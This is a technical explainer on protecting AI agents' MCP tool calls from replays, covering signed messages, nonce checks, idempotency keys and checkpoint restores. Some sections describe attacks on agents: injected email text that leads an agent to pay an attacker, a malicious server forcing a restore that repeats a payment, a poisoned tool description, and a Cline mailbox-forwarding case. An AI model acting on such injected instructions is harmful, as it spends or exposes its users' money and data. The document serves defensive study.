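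IDs from different clients also collide. According to GCVE's *GHSA-345p-7cg4-v4c7*, a security advisory for the official TypeScript library, MCP client libraries number their messages from 0. Some servers handled several clients through one shared object and sent responses to the wrong client because two requests had the same ID. A server that treated IDs as nonces across all its clients would reject the second client's first request as a replay. The example client in Yan and colleagues' paper generates random IDs, which would avoid these collisions, but MCP doesn't require them.

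The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now lets clients reuse the ID of an answered request, so current servers can't reject every repeated ID. A developer who wants replay protection has to add a separate nonce. The natural place for it is `_meta`, the part of a request MCP reserves for additional data, under a key with the developer's own prefix.

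## MCPS and Microsoft's gateway: implementing signed, single-use messages

AttestMCP's description leaves out details that a developer needs, such as the exact fields its HMAC covers. MCPS, a proposed security layer for MCP, and Microsoft's draft gateway specification both define the signed fields and the order in which a receiver checks a message. Microsoft has also published working code. If developers follow the order in either document literally, two copies of a payment request that arrive together can both succeed.

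### The signed envelope in MCPS

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that clients and servers sign every message with a private key. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI is the only author, and version 01 is dated 21 August 2026. The draft is a work in progress that the IETF has not endorsed, and the IETF's entry for the first version, from March, lists no responsible area director or publication stream. The draft contains no measurements or attack tests.

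With MCPS, the invoice payment looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcps": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "passport_id": "ap_(UUID)",
    "timestamp": "2026-10-01T10:00:00Z",
    "nonce": "(16 random bytes in hexadecimal)",
    "signature": "(64 bytes in base64)"
  },
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-204", "amount_eur": 500 }
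  }
}
```

The client produces the signature in three steps:

1. It canonicalizes the message without the `mcps` field and computes the SHA-256 digest.
2. It puts the digest, nonce, passport ID and timestamp into a small JSON object and canonicalizes that too.
3. It signs the result with ECDSA, a common signature algorithm.

So an attacker can't change the nonce or the timestamp of a copied message without invalidating the signature. The server accepts a message for 300 seconds after its timestamp, plus 60 seconds to allow for inaccurate clocks, and must keep each nonce at least that long.

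The passport ID identifies an Agent Passport, a signed record that links a public key to an agent and to one server address. A server with a different address therefore rejects a copied payment. But the address check covers only the scheme, host name and port. If a company runs a test server at `/test` and the real one at `/live` on the same host, and each has its own nonce store, an attacker can copy a payment sent to the test server and resend it to the real one.

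The opening example in the *MCPS Developer Guide*, which accompanies a software package for MCPS, verifies a message with a function that takes only the message and a public key. The guide describes this function as checking the signature and the five-minute window, but doesn't mention the nonce. Developers who use the package should send the same message twice and confirm that the second one fails verification.

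### Trust levels and signed tool definitions

A Trust Authority, which can be any organisation, issues passports. The draft defines five levels of trust:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L0 | none; all self-signed passports belong here |
| L1 | signed messages and a passport from any Trust Authority |
| L2 | a passport from a Trust Authority that the receiver has chosen to trust |
| L3 | also valid signatures on tool definitions, and proof that the passport holder controls the address |
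| L4 | also authentication of both sides, live revocation checks and a security audit |

The draft's rules for L1 contradict each other. Its table accepts a passport from any Trust Authority, but another rule assigns L0 to every passport that doesn't trace back to a trusted authority. A receiver that follows both rules would assign L1 only to passports that also meet the main condition for L2.

For tool definitions, MCPS combines a provider's signature, as in ETDI, with a local hash pin. The client stores the pin under the server's address and the tool's name. If the digest changes, the client by default asks the user at L1 and L2 and rejects the tool at L3 and L4.

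The signature covers only the tool's name, description and input schema, and the author's address, although Sharif describes it as covering the "full tool object". It again omits annotations such as `readOnlyHint`. It also omits the signing date, so a client can't rely on the date to tell an old definition from a new one.

A malicious provider could also exploit the way the draft describes the pin comparison. Each definition arrives with a signature and a `tool_hash` field. The client verifies the signature and then compares the received `tool_hash` with its pin. The provider can sign a poisoned description and send the old `tool_hash` with it. Both checks pass, so the client accepts the new description. To prevent this, the client has to compute the hash itself from the definition it received, a step the draft's procedure doesn't include.

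### A second valid signature for the same message

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Anyone who has a valid signature can make a second one for the same message without the private key by replacing *s* with *n − s*, where *n* is a constant set by the elliptic curve.

This works because of how the receiver checks a signature. From the signed data it derives a number *z*, and with the sender's public key *Q* and a standard point *G* it computes a point on a curve:

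*R = s⁻¹(zG + rQ)*

The signature is valid if the horizontal coordinate of *R* equals *r*. Replacing *s* with *n − s* turns *R* into *−R*, its mirror image across the horizontal axis. The horizontal coordinate stays the same, so the altered signature is also valid.

MCPS requires servers to index the nonce so that they can recognise replays. If a server instead stored a hash of each whole message, an attacker could copy a payment and change its signature to another valid one. The copy would have a different hash, so the server would pay again. A server that indexes the nonce would find it already stored and reject the copy.

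The draft also requires signers to use the smaller of the two possible values of *s*. Receivers could stop the attack by rejecting the larger value, but for compatibility with other software, the draft has them convert it to the smaller one and continue. The altered signature therefore still passes, and only the nonce check stops the copy.

An attacker could defeat an index of whole messages even more easily by adding a space between two fields. The signature would still be valid because MCPS canonicalizes the message, which removes the space, before checking the signature. This would work even with an algorithm that allows only one valid signature per message.

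### Removing the protection during negotiation

A client and server can use MCPS only if both support it, so they announce their support when they connect. In a downgrade attack, someone who can alter these first messages removes the announcements or weakens the settings, so each side may treat the other as running older software.

To expose such changes, each side computes a digest of the client's and the server's opening messages as it saw them:

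*SHA-256(client's parameters ‖ server's result)*

Each side then signs its digest and sends it to the other. If an attacker changed the server's required level from L3 to L2 in transit, the two digests differ and both sides must disconnect. The attacker can't produce a matching signature without a private key.

The check does not help if the attacker removes MCPS completely. When the server's answer contains no `mcps` entry, the draft lets the client continue at L0, where it does not require a signed digest, unless the client's settings demand a higher level. If the server also accepts clients without MCPS, the session continues unprotected. A client should therefore keep a record of which servers have used MCPS and refuse to connect to them without it, and a payment server should refuse all unsigned calls.

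The draft also negotiates in the `initialize` handshake, which MCP dropped three weeks before Sharif's August version. An updated draft could instead use the capabilities that clients now include in every request, because the request's signature would cover them too.

### How MCPS differs from DPoP

DPoP is an older mechanism that also requires the sender to sign with a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) describes it and is an IETF Proposed Standard. An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. DPoP links the token to the client's public key and requires the client to send a newly signed proof with each request, so someone who finds only the token in a log can't use it.

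The proof contains a unique identifier, a timestamp, the HTTP method, the web address and a hash of the token, but not the body of the request. This omission matters for MCP because a client sends all its tool calls to a server with the same method and usually to the same address. An attacker who intercepts a `list_files` call, along with its token and proof, before it reaches the server can replace the body with a `pay_invoice` call, and the proof is still valid. TLS normally prevents this, but a compromised gateway that decrypts the traffic could make this change.

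Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep DPoP simple, and they allow extensions to sign more data. They also leave the replay check optional. A server can store each proof's identifier and reject repeats, but they acknowledge that this may not be feasible when several servers share an address without sharing data.

| | DPoP | MCPS | Microsoft's Rust signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender signs | method, address and token hash | the MCP message | the payload text |
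| Key | client's private key | private key on each side | secret shared by both sides |
| Single-use check | optional | required | required |
| Server's responses | unsigned | signed | signed if the developer adds it |
| Recipient | in the signed address | through the passport | not included |

DPoP requires a new proof for each HTTP request, so Sharif is wrong to say that it signs once per session, in contrast to MCPS, which signs every message. The more important difference is that MCPS signs the tool's name and arguments.

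DPoP handles downgrades without a negotiation between client and server. The token is linked to a key, and a server that supports both DPoP and ordinary tokens must reject a linked token that arrives without a proof. A server without DPoP support will probably accept it, so during a gradual upgrade, an attacker with a stolen token can look for a server that the operator hasn't upgraded.

### Two copies at the same moment

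Microsoft's specification requires a receiver to check messages in this order:

1. Read the timestamp and reject the message if the format is invalid.
2. Reject the message if it is older than the replay window, five minutes by default.
3. Look up the nonce and reject the message if the nonce is already there.
4. Recompute the HMAC and compare it with the one in the message.
5. Store the nonce and accept the message.

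The nonce lookup and the storage are separate steps with the HMAC computation between them. If a server handles several messages at once, an original and its copy can go through the steps side by side:

| Time | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 ms | finds no stored nonce | |
| 0.02 ms | | finds no stored nonce |
| 0.05 ms | the HMAC is valid | |
| 0.07 ms | | the HMAC is valid |
| 0.08 ms | stores the nonce; the server pays | |
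| 0.10 ms | | stores the same nonce; the server pays again |

The times are invented, but this order of events is possible on any server with more than one worker. An attacker can send a hundred copies at once, which makes it likely that several arrive before the server stores the nonce. MCPS has the same weakness because it looks up the nonce in step 4 but doesn't store it until step 10, after checking the passport and the signature.

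The Rust code in Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0* uses a safer order. It checks the timestamp first and the HMAC second, and then calls a function named `reserve`, which works like this:

```
lock the nonce store
    delete expired nonces
    if the nonce is in the store: return "replay"
    otherwise: add the nonce and return "new"
unlock the nonce store
```

The lock makes the other messages wait until one message has completed both the nonce lookup and the storage. The original's nonce is therefore already stored when the copy gets the lock, and the copy fails.

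The `reserve` step also has to come after the HMAC check. If it came first, simultaneous copies would still fail, but an attacker who saw a payment in transit could send its nonce to the server before the payment arrived, with an invalid HMAC. The server would store the nonce and then reject the genuine payment as a replay.

The code is inefficient on busy servers because it searches the whole store for expired nonces twice per message, once before the timestamp check and once inside `reserve`. At 1,000 messages a second with a five-minute lifetime, the store holds 300,000 nonces, and the server would have to examine 600 million entries a second. Sorting the nonces by expiry time would avoid most of this work.

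Developers also have to call the verification themselves. Like the fingerprint comparison, it isn't among the checks the specification requires before every tool call.

### Where one signed field ends and the next begins

The HMAC covers one string of bytes, so the sender has to join the fields first. The text of Microsoft's specification calls for a separator between them, but its formula has none:

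```
canonical = payload + nonce + timestamp + (sender_id or "")
```

Two developers could follow this section and compute different HMACs for the same message. The version without a separator is also insecure. Suppose the payload ends with a line break, shown here as ⏎, and the nonce begins with `9f3c`. An attacker moves the line break from the payload to the nonce:

```
original:  payload = {...}⏎    nonce = 9f3c...
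copy:      payload = {...}     nonce = ⏎9f3c...
```

The two versions are identical once their parts are joined, so the HMAC stays valid. The JSON has the same meaning with or without the final line break. But the server hasn't seen the copy's nonce, so it pays a second time. Under the specification, the sender has to generate a unique nonce, such as a UUID, but the receiver doesn't have to check its format. That check would have stopped the copy.

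Microsoft's Rust code does separate the timestamp, nonce and payload, using colons. The timestamp is a number, so the first colon always marks its end. But the code accepts any text as a nonce, including text with colons, so the boundary between the nonce and payload can be ambiguous. If the payload is the plain text `cancel:order-5`, an attacker can move `cancel` into the nonce and leave `order-5` as the payload without changing the joined string.

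This shouldn't work with complete MCP messages, because they are JSON objects and the text after any of their colons isn't valid JSON on its own. But the signer accepts any text, so a developer who uses it to sign anything else could be vulnerable. Rejecting nonces that aren't exactly 32 hexadecimal digits or writing each field's length before the field would solve the problem. MCPS avoids the problem by signing a JSON object in which every field has a name.

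The code also differs from the specification by putting the fields in a different order, leaving out the sender's identifier, writing the timestamp as a number instead of a date, and encoding the HMAC in base64 instead of hexadecimal. A program that follows the specification exactly would therefore reject messages from the Rust library. The code accepts any non-empty key, while the specification requires at least 32 bytes. The first example in Microsoft's *agentmesh-mcp 3.4.0*, a standalone package with a signer of the same name, uses a readable 22-character phrase as its key.

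### Inaccurate clocks

Microsoft's specification rejects messages that are too old but has no rule for timestamps in the future. If a client's clock is an hour fast and the server deletes each nonce after five minutes, an attacker has about an hour to replay a payment.

The Rust code limits both directions. It rejects a message if its timestamp differs from the server's clock by more than a set tolerance, whether ahead or behind. A second setting determines how long the server keeps each nonce. The code requires only that both are above zero, and some combinations are unsafe:

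| Tolerance | Nonce kept for | Client's clock | When a copy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 120 s | accurate | never |
| 60 s | 120 s | 60 s fast | for one second, 120 s after the payment |
| 60 s | 121 s | up to 60 s fast | never |
| 300 s | 60 s | accurate | every 60 s until 300 s, up to five times |

The second row results from how the code handles the last second. If the clock is 60 seconds fast, the payment stays valid for 120 seconds after it arrives. In the last of those seconds, the code still accepts the timestamp but has already deleted the nonce, so the nonce lifetime has to be longer than twice the tolerance. The library's own tests use the values 60 and 120, so developers may well copy them.

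DPoP lets a server handle clock differences by sending the client a value that contains the server's own time. The client includes this value in its next proofs, and the server compares the time in it with its own clock instead of relying on the client's. Fett and colleagues call this value a nonce, although the client may use it several times and a separate identifier makes each proof unique. If the server attaches a new value to an ordinary response, the client needs no extra request to get it.

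A server-supplied value also prevents people from signing requests in advance. In an example from Fett and colleagues, a bank employee generates proofs with future timestamps on a work computer and uses them later from another machine, which evades the bank's controls. The employee can't do this if each proof must contain an unpredictable value that the server issued recently.

### Restarts and several instances

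The Rust library's built-in nonce store is in memory, so a restart empties it. The remedy described earlier was to reject messages timestamped before the restart time plus an allowance for fast clocks. That works badly here because the library applies the same tolerance to past and future timestamps. With a five-minute tolerance, the allowance would also have to be five minutes, so the server would reject calls from clients with accurate clocks for the first five minutes after every restart.

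Running several instances behind a load balancer causes a similar problem, even without restarts. Suppose a billing service has eight instances, each with its own store. If one instance processes a 500-euro payment and an attacker replays the message once to each of the other seven, the service pays 4,000 euros in total.

A shared store prevents this and keeps the nonces when a single instance restarts. Microsoft's specification requires support for an external store, and Sharif suggests Redis, a fast database that many web services use for temporary data. The developer again has to combine lookup and storage in one step. If each instance checks Redis for the nonce and then saves it with a second command, two instances can both find it missing before either saves it. A single Redis command can check whether the nonce exists, save it if it doesn't, and set its expiry time.

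If the shared store reports an error, the Rust code rejects the message. This is the right choice for payments, but it means that an outage of the store stops all signed calls. There is also a small risk when the main Redis server fails and a standby takes over, because the standby may not have received the latest nonces and would then accept copies of the messages that used them.

An operator can avoid the shared store if the load balancer always sends messages with the same nonce to the same instance. An attacker can't change the nonce without invalidating the signature, so a replayed message reaches the instance that already recorded its nonce. When the operator adds or removes an instance, however, the load balancer assigns some nonces to different instances, and their records have to move too.

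Sharif also permits a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports an unused nonce as used. This error is safe because the server only rejects a legitimate call, and the client can sign a new one. But an ordinary Bloom filter can't delete individual entries, so the server would need to start a new filter every few minutes and keep the previous one until its messages expire.

### Shared secrets and key pairs

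With an HMAC, anyone who can check a message can also create one. If all eight billing instances have the key, an attacker who breaks into one of them can sign payments in the client's name. With key pairs, the instances need only the client's public key, which an attacker can't use to sign payments.

Sharing one secret among different servers is worse, because the Rust code doesn't include the recipient in the signed text. If two servers have the same secret but separate stores, a message for one also works at the other. Each pair of client and server therefore needs its own secret, so the imaginary company with 500 employees and 20 servers would need 10,000 secrets. With MCPS it would need only 520 key pairs, but no fewer credentials, because each client needs a separate passport for every server address.

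Signatures are also better evidence than HMACs if a customer denies ordering a payment, because the billing company could have computed an HMAC itself. Sharif warns that logs of signed messages can have legal consequences and recommends deciding in advance how long to keep them.

HMACs remain a reasonable choice for one client and one server under the same management, because they are faster to compute and don't require a Trust Authority.

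### What a proxy can still change

A proxy without the signing key can't alter the arguments of a signed call or give a copy a new nonce. It can still do other things:

- It can drop a message, or hold it back and deliver it late, up to six minutes after its timestamp with the default settings of MCPS.
- It can change HTTP headers, which neither MCPS nor Microsoft's signer covers.
- It can remove the `mcps` field, which works if the server accepts unsigned messages.
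- It can hold back a signed response and deliver it as the answer to a later request with the same ID. The response is valid and its nonce is new, because MCPS doesn't link a response to the nonce of the request.

Someone could use the last method to show an agent an outdated account balance. If a client never reuses IDs, even after a restart, the proxy has no later request to attach the old response to.

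Even an honest proxy invalidates the server's signature if it edits a tool's result. Microsoft's gateway can do this to remove passwords or suspicious instructions before the result reaches the agent. The gateway then has to verify the original and sign the edited version with its own key, so the client has to trust the gateway for everything it receives.

MCPS has an optional defence against a proxy that secretly relays messages between client and server. Both sides include a value from their TLS connection in the signature, and the values differ if the proxy has a separate connection to each. But a company's own load balancer often ends the client's TLS connection and opens a new one to the server, in which case the check would reject every message.

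### What the NSA asks for

In its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency recommends signing and verifying MCP messages, especially sensitive ones. It notes that MCP relies on TLS and can't itself detect changes to a message. The agency proposes signatures inside the JSON that tie each request to its time and context, and it wants messages to include an expiry time and data for replay protection.

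The guidance doesn't specify a format, a validity window, or how to store used nonces. Neither MCPS nor Microsoft's Rust signer matches it exactly. Both record when the sender created a message and let the receiver decide when it expires. This is arguably safer, because a careless or compromised client could otherwise choose an expiry date a year away. MCPS covers part of the context through the server's address in the passport, while Microsoft's signer covers only the context that the developer puts in the payload.

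The NSA also recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and using the logs to help detect repeated requests. If a nonce check misses a replay, two payments with the same nonce in the log would reveal it afterwards. Operators should restrict who can read these logs and keep access tokens out of them.

The agency advises caution with security proxies for MCP, which it describes as limited and still maturing. Microsoft's toolkit, still a public preview, fits that description. Before relying on the toolkit or on MCPS, an operator can test the main risks by sending two copies of a signed payment request at the same moment, one copy to each instance, and another after a restart, then checking that the server pays only once.

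## Repeated actions that a nonce does not stop

A server that checks nonces correctly can still pay the same bill twice, because the second request may arrive with a new nonce. The server needs an idempotency key to recognise that two requests are for the same payment. The client creates this key once for each intended action and repeats it in every retry, while giving each request its own nonce.

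Suppose an agent orders a $100 payment to a supplier. Its client puts nonce N1 and idempotency key K1 in the order, signs the whole message and sends it, and the server pays. The server checks the nonce first, then the key. The table shows four ways a second order might follow.

| Second order | Nonce | Key | Nonce check | Idempotency check | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker resends a copy from the network | N1 | K1 | rejects it | not reached | $100 |
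| The client retries after getting no reply | N2 | K1 | accepts it | finds K1 and returns the first result | $100 |
| An agent restored from a checkpoint composes the call again | N3 | K2 | accepts it | treats it as a new payment | $200 |
| Injected text misleads the agent into ordering another payment | N4 | K3 | accepts it | treats it as a new payment | $200 |

In the first case, the idempotency check alone would have prevented a second payment, but the server would have sent the attacker the stored receipt. PolicyLayer's *What is a Replay Attack (Tool Call)?*, a vendor's glossary entry, claims that idempotency keys prevent replay however the attacker captured the call. That is true only if the attacker can't change the key. If the message is unsigned, the attacker can replace K1 with a new value, and the server will pay again.

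### A payment whose reply never arrives

The server receives the order, records N1 and pays. Then the connection breaks, and the client never gets the receipt. If the client resends the identical message, the server finds N1 in its store and rejects the message as a replay. The rejection shows that the server accepted the first message, but not whether the payment went through, because the server records the nonce before it acts and would send the same rejection if the bank had refused the transfer.

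The client could sign the order again with a new nonce, and MCP requires a new request after a response stream breaks. But without an idempotency key, the server would treat the new request as a second order and pay another $100.

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, proposed a standard way to send such keys with web requests. Version 07 of their Internet-Draft expired on 18 April 2026, but payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use a header with this name. The draft recommends these responses:

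| What the server finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A new key | process the request |
| A known key, and the first request has finished | return its stored result, whether success or error |
| A known key, and the first request is still running | error 409 |
| A known key with different request data | error 422 |
| No key, although the operation requires one | error 400 |

In the lost-reply case, the client sends the order again with N2 and K1. The nonce is new, so the server accepts the message, finds K1 and returns the original receipt without paying again.

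The server can store a fingerprint of the first request, such as a checksum of the whole payload or of selected fields, to detect whether a later request contains different data. If a model rewrites the order and changes the payment note from "October invoice" to "Invoice for October", a checksum of the whole payload no longer matches and the server returns error 422. A fingerprint of only the payee, amount and currency would ignore the new wording but still detect a changed amount.

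Storing results takes more space than storing nonces. The framework in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) keeps each result for 24 hours by default. At 100 calls a second, that is 8.6 million results, or about 17 gigabytes if each takes two kilobytes. A five-minute nonce window at the same rate needs only about 30,000 nonces. Keeping results for less time saves space, but a retry that arrives after the server has deleted the result causes a second payment. An agent that stops on Friday evening and resumes on Monday would miss a 24-hour limit.

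The stored results can also contain private data. Jena and Dalal warn that an attacker who guesses another client's key could retrieve that client's result. They recommend using random keys and looking up results by the key combined with information about the client that only the server has.

The hardest part is saving the key and making the payment as one operation. If the payment is an entry in the server's own database, the server can write both in a single transaction. If an outside bank makes the payment, the server may crash after the bank has paid but before saving the result. Like the client, the server then doesn't know whether the payment went through, so it should send the bank an idempotency key with the original request and reuse that key after the restart.

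### Payment protocols with optional or missing keys

Agent payment protocols don't always require idempotency keys. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four of them in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for sequences of steps that break a stated rule. One is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which agents use to buy from online merchants. Its ordinary web interface requires an idempotency key for changes to a checkout, but its MCP version makes the key optional. The researchers wrote a checkout request without a key that still conformed to the MCP version's schema. In their model, replaying such a request repeated both the payment and the order.

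In one draft payment method of the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), the server adds the cost of a request to the session's spending total before it replies. If the reply gets lost and the client retries, the server may count the cost twice. Jiang and colleagues showed this only in their model, because the software library they examined doesn't implement this kind of session.

In another test, a server accepted a payment and then returned an error instead of the purchased data. A client that started the purchase over paid twice, while one that retried with its original payment credential paid once. An idempotency key should therefore cover the whole purchase, because a client can't safely ask for the missing data if the key covers only the transfer.

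These results concern what the specifications permit. A merchant's software may have additional checks, and Jiang and colleagues don't present their findings as demonstrated flaws in live services.

### Agents that repeat work after a restart

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's progress. After a crash, the agent framework can load the latest checkpoint and continue from there instead of repeating hours of work. But restoring the agent doesn't reverse a payment it made after the checkpoint.

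LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows, divides a workflow into nodes. LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that LangGraph resumes an interrupted workflow by restarting the interrupted node from the beginning, although it defines durable execution as letting a process resume exactly where it left off. When a workflow pauses for human approval, any code in the node before the pause also runs again on resuming, according to LangChain. In the forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that their team would have to split such nodes in two so that the work a person is checking runs only once.

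Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, turned this behaviour into an attack on a LangGraph payment workflow:

1. The user approves an invoice, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint.
2. The next node pays the invoice through an honest payment service.
3. The same node requests a receipt from a server that the attacker controls, and that server returns an error.
4. The node fails, so LangGraph doesn't save the payment.
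5. LangGraph resumes from the checkpoint, where the invoice is approved but unpaid, and the node pays again.

The second payment is a new call, and the workflow gave the payment service no stable key to link it to the first. The attacker therefore doesn't need to copy a message or change the checkpoint.

LangChain recommends putting each operation with an outside effect in a separate task. LangGraph then saves the payment's result before the receipt request can fail, and the resumed node reads that result instead of paying again. This stops the attack as described if LangGraph saves the result promptly. Its fastest mode saves nothing until the workflow exits, so a crash partway through loses the record. The safest mode saves before each new step but slows the workflow somewhat.

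Even then, the agent can crash after the bank has paid but before LangGraph saves the result. According to LangChain's documentation, an unfinished task will run again, so developers should use idempotency keys or check for an existing result first.

Saving the checkpoint before the payment doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to resources, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. When the action came first, 90 workflows recovered incorrectly, typically by repeating it, compared with 93 when the checkpoint came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The researchers placed every failure at the worst point, so these figures don't indicate how often incorrect recovery happens in practice.

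In the larger test, 40 of 1,735 runs (2.3%) left an outside effect in place that the restored agent had no record of. Most of the runs used local files, databases or simulated environments. Agents that regularly send emails or payments would probably have this problem more often.

### What durable-execution systems guarantee

Companies already run long business processes on durable-execution systems, which save the result of each step so that a program can continue after a crash. In the widely used system Temporal, a step with outside effects is usually an Activity. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, the system guarantees that a retryable Activity will be observed as completed exactly once, but the Activity may run several times. The bank may therefore receive two orders even though the program receives only one result.

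In an example from Temporal's documentation, quoted in the forum post *Committing to DB at the end of an activity and Activity Idempotency*, a worker finishes its task but crashes just before reporting it. Temporal has no record of the success, so it starts the Activity again, which could charge a customer twice.

Temporal suggests making the idempotency key from the workflow run's ID and the Activity's ID, since both stay the same across retries. But if an operator starts a new run for the same invoice, the run ID changes and so does the key.

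AWS has a similar library. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* says developers should generate the key inside a saved step. Code outside a saved step runs again after a crash, so a random key generated there would be different the second time, and the payment service couldn't recognise the retry.

For services that don't accept keys, AWS offers a mode that records that a step has started before running it. If the developer has also turned off retries, the library responds to a crash by reporting that the step was interrupted instead of running it again. "At most once" would describe this combination more accurately than AWS's guarantee that the step runs exactly once. If the program crashes after recording the start but before contacting the bank, the supplier gets nothing, and someone has to check with the bank before trying again.

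### Keys that change when the model writes the call again

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that generates its own reference number for each transfer. The experiment ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. In all 10 trials, after a restore from a checkpoint, the agent sent the transfer again with a new number and the bank paid again. Another 10 runs without a restore produced no duplicates.

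Zheng and colleagues attribute this to language models, which may write a call differently each time even at settings meant to make their output repeatable. By contrast, they expect a traditional program's retries to be identical. But an ordinary program that generates a random number after the checkpoint would fail too, as the AWS warning shows. The experiment mainly shows that a key is useless if restoring the checkpoint erases it.

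Models cause an additional problem because they may change an action when they repeat it. A restored agent may reword the payment note, choose a different payment tool, or split $100 into two payments of $50. *Agent-First Tool API* adds that a model may repeat a call because the first result was ambiguous or has dropped out of its context. The client then has no indication that the call is a retry, so a program that gives each call a random key would give this one a new key.

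AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends deriving the key from the operation's inputs, and *Agent-First Tool API* computes it from input fields that the tool's developer selects. The selection determines which payments count as the same:

| How the program makes the key | The restored agent repeats the payment | The user wants two separate $100 payments |
|---|---|---|
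| Random, after the checkpoint | pays twice | makes both |
| Random, saved in the checkpoint with the task | pays once if the agent reuses the saved key | makes both if each has its own key |
| Hash of all the arguments | pays once only if the arguments are identical | may block the second |
| Payee and invoice number | pays once, even if the note changes | makes both if they have different invoice numbers |

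The last option seems best for invoices because the key identifies the debt, which stays the same however the model writes the order. If the supplier accepts instalments, the key also needs an instalment number. For a payment without an invoice, the application can create a key when the user approves the payment and store it with the approval, outside any agent state that a restore can reset.

Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy called ACRFence for cases where no reliable key exists. It records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the record. If only details such as the reference number differ, the proxy returns the recorded result. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not implemented ACRFence when they published the design. The second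 model could misclassify a genuine new payment as a retry, or an attacker could manipulate its output.

The same team collected complaints about repeated or badly reversed actions in 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after retries. The list is evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how common. It also includes cases without a checkpoint, such as a voice-agent framework that ran tools twice while preparing a reply in advance.

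### A second payment that the agent really orders

Now suppose nothing crashes and the agent has paid the $100. Someone then emails the agent, claiming that the transfer failed and asking for another $100 to a new account. If the agent acts on the email, the client signs a new order with a fresh nonce and a new key. The server has no technical reason to refuse the order, because it looks like a genuine second payment.

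A key based on the payee and invoice number can't connect the two orders, because the payee is different. With a key based on the invoice number alone, the server would find the first payment under the same key, detect the new account and return error 422. The attacker can avoid this by putting a new invoice number in the email.

Stopping this payment requires information from outside the message, such as a list of approved suppliers or a purchase order that authorizes only one payment. PolicyLayer suggests limiting how often an agent can make identical calls. That could stop an agent stuck in a loop, but the attacker needs only one payment and can ask for $101 so that the call doesn't match an earlier one.

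### Chio's execution nonce

Chio is a Rust library that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. It also has a nonce, but with a different purpose from those in AttestMCP and MCPS. Chio's *execution_nonce.rs* describes a short-lived permission for one particular call:

1. The agent asks Chio's central component, the kernel, for permission to pay the supplier $100.
2. If the policy allows the call, the kernel signs a nonce that names the agent, the capability (the grant that authorizes the call), the server and the tool. The nonce also includes a SHA-256 hash of the canonicalized arguments.
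3. Before paying, the tool server presents the nonce for verification.
4. The verification code checks the format, the expiry time, the five bound values and the signature, in that order. Finally it marks the nonce as used.

The permission lasts 30 seconds by default. Chio's design addresses the gap between approval and execution. Without it, an attacker who controls a component between the kernel and the payment server could wait for the approval and then change the order. With the nonce, these substitutions fail:

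| Attempted change | Why verification fails |
|---|---|
| $900 instead of $100, or a different account | the arguments have a different hash |
| A different tool on the same server | the tool name doesn't match |
| The same tool on a different server | the server doesn't match |
| Another agent's identity or another capability | the subject or capability doesn't match |
| A rewritten nonce that fits the changed call | the kernel's signature is invalid |
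| The approved call a second time | the nonce is already used |
| The approved call after 30 seconds | the nonce has expired |

The tool server's developer has to calculate the expected hash from the arguments the server is about to use, because the verification function only compares the two hashes it receives. If the developer copies the expected hash from the nonce, the two always match, and an attacker can change an argument such as the amount.

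The feature is also off by default. Unless an operator turns it on, the kernel issues no nonces and the verification does nothing.

This binding would help against another attack that Zheng and colleagues demonstrated. An employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and uses the same token to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded against a server that checked only the token's signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

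Chio would reject the second deletion both because the nonce is already used and because the other customer's name changes the hash. However, the employee must not be able to restore an earlier version of the list of used nonces. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot.

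Chio's nonce doesn't replace an idempotency key. If the payment server's reply gets lost, a retry with the same nonce fails. The agent can request a new nonce from the kernel, and the server then pays again unless it recognises the order. Developers can use both by making the idempotency key an argument of the tool. The parameter hash then covers the key, so nobody can replace it between approval and payment.

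The hash covers only the arguments. In another attack by Wu and colleagues, the coding assistant Cline set up email forwarding with a tool that always acted on the selected mailbox. The agent first created a forwarding rule for a test mailbox and then selected the user's real mailbox for a harmless check. A malicious server caused an error, the user restored the earlier task history, and the agent created the rule again, this time on the real mailbox. The mailbox isn't an argument of the tool, so both calls have the same argument hash. A safer tool would require the mailbox's address in every call.

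The misled agent's second payment passes every Chio check if the policy permits it. The kernel issues a nonce for every call it allows, and the nonce shows only that the kernel approved that exact call within the last 30 seconds. Suppose the policy allows any payment up to $200. The agent requests a second $100 payment to the attacker's account, the kernel signs a nonce for that account and amount, and the server makes the payment. A policy that allowed only known suppliers would have blocked the payment, as would a daily limit of $150.
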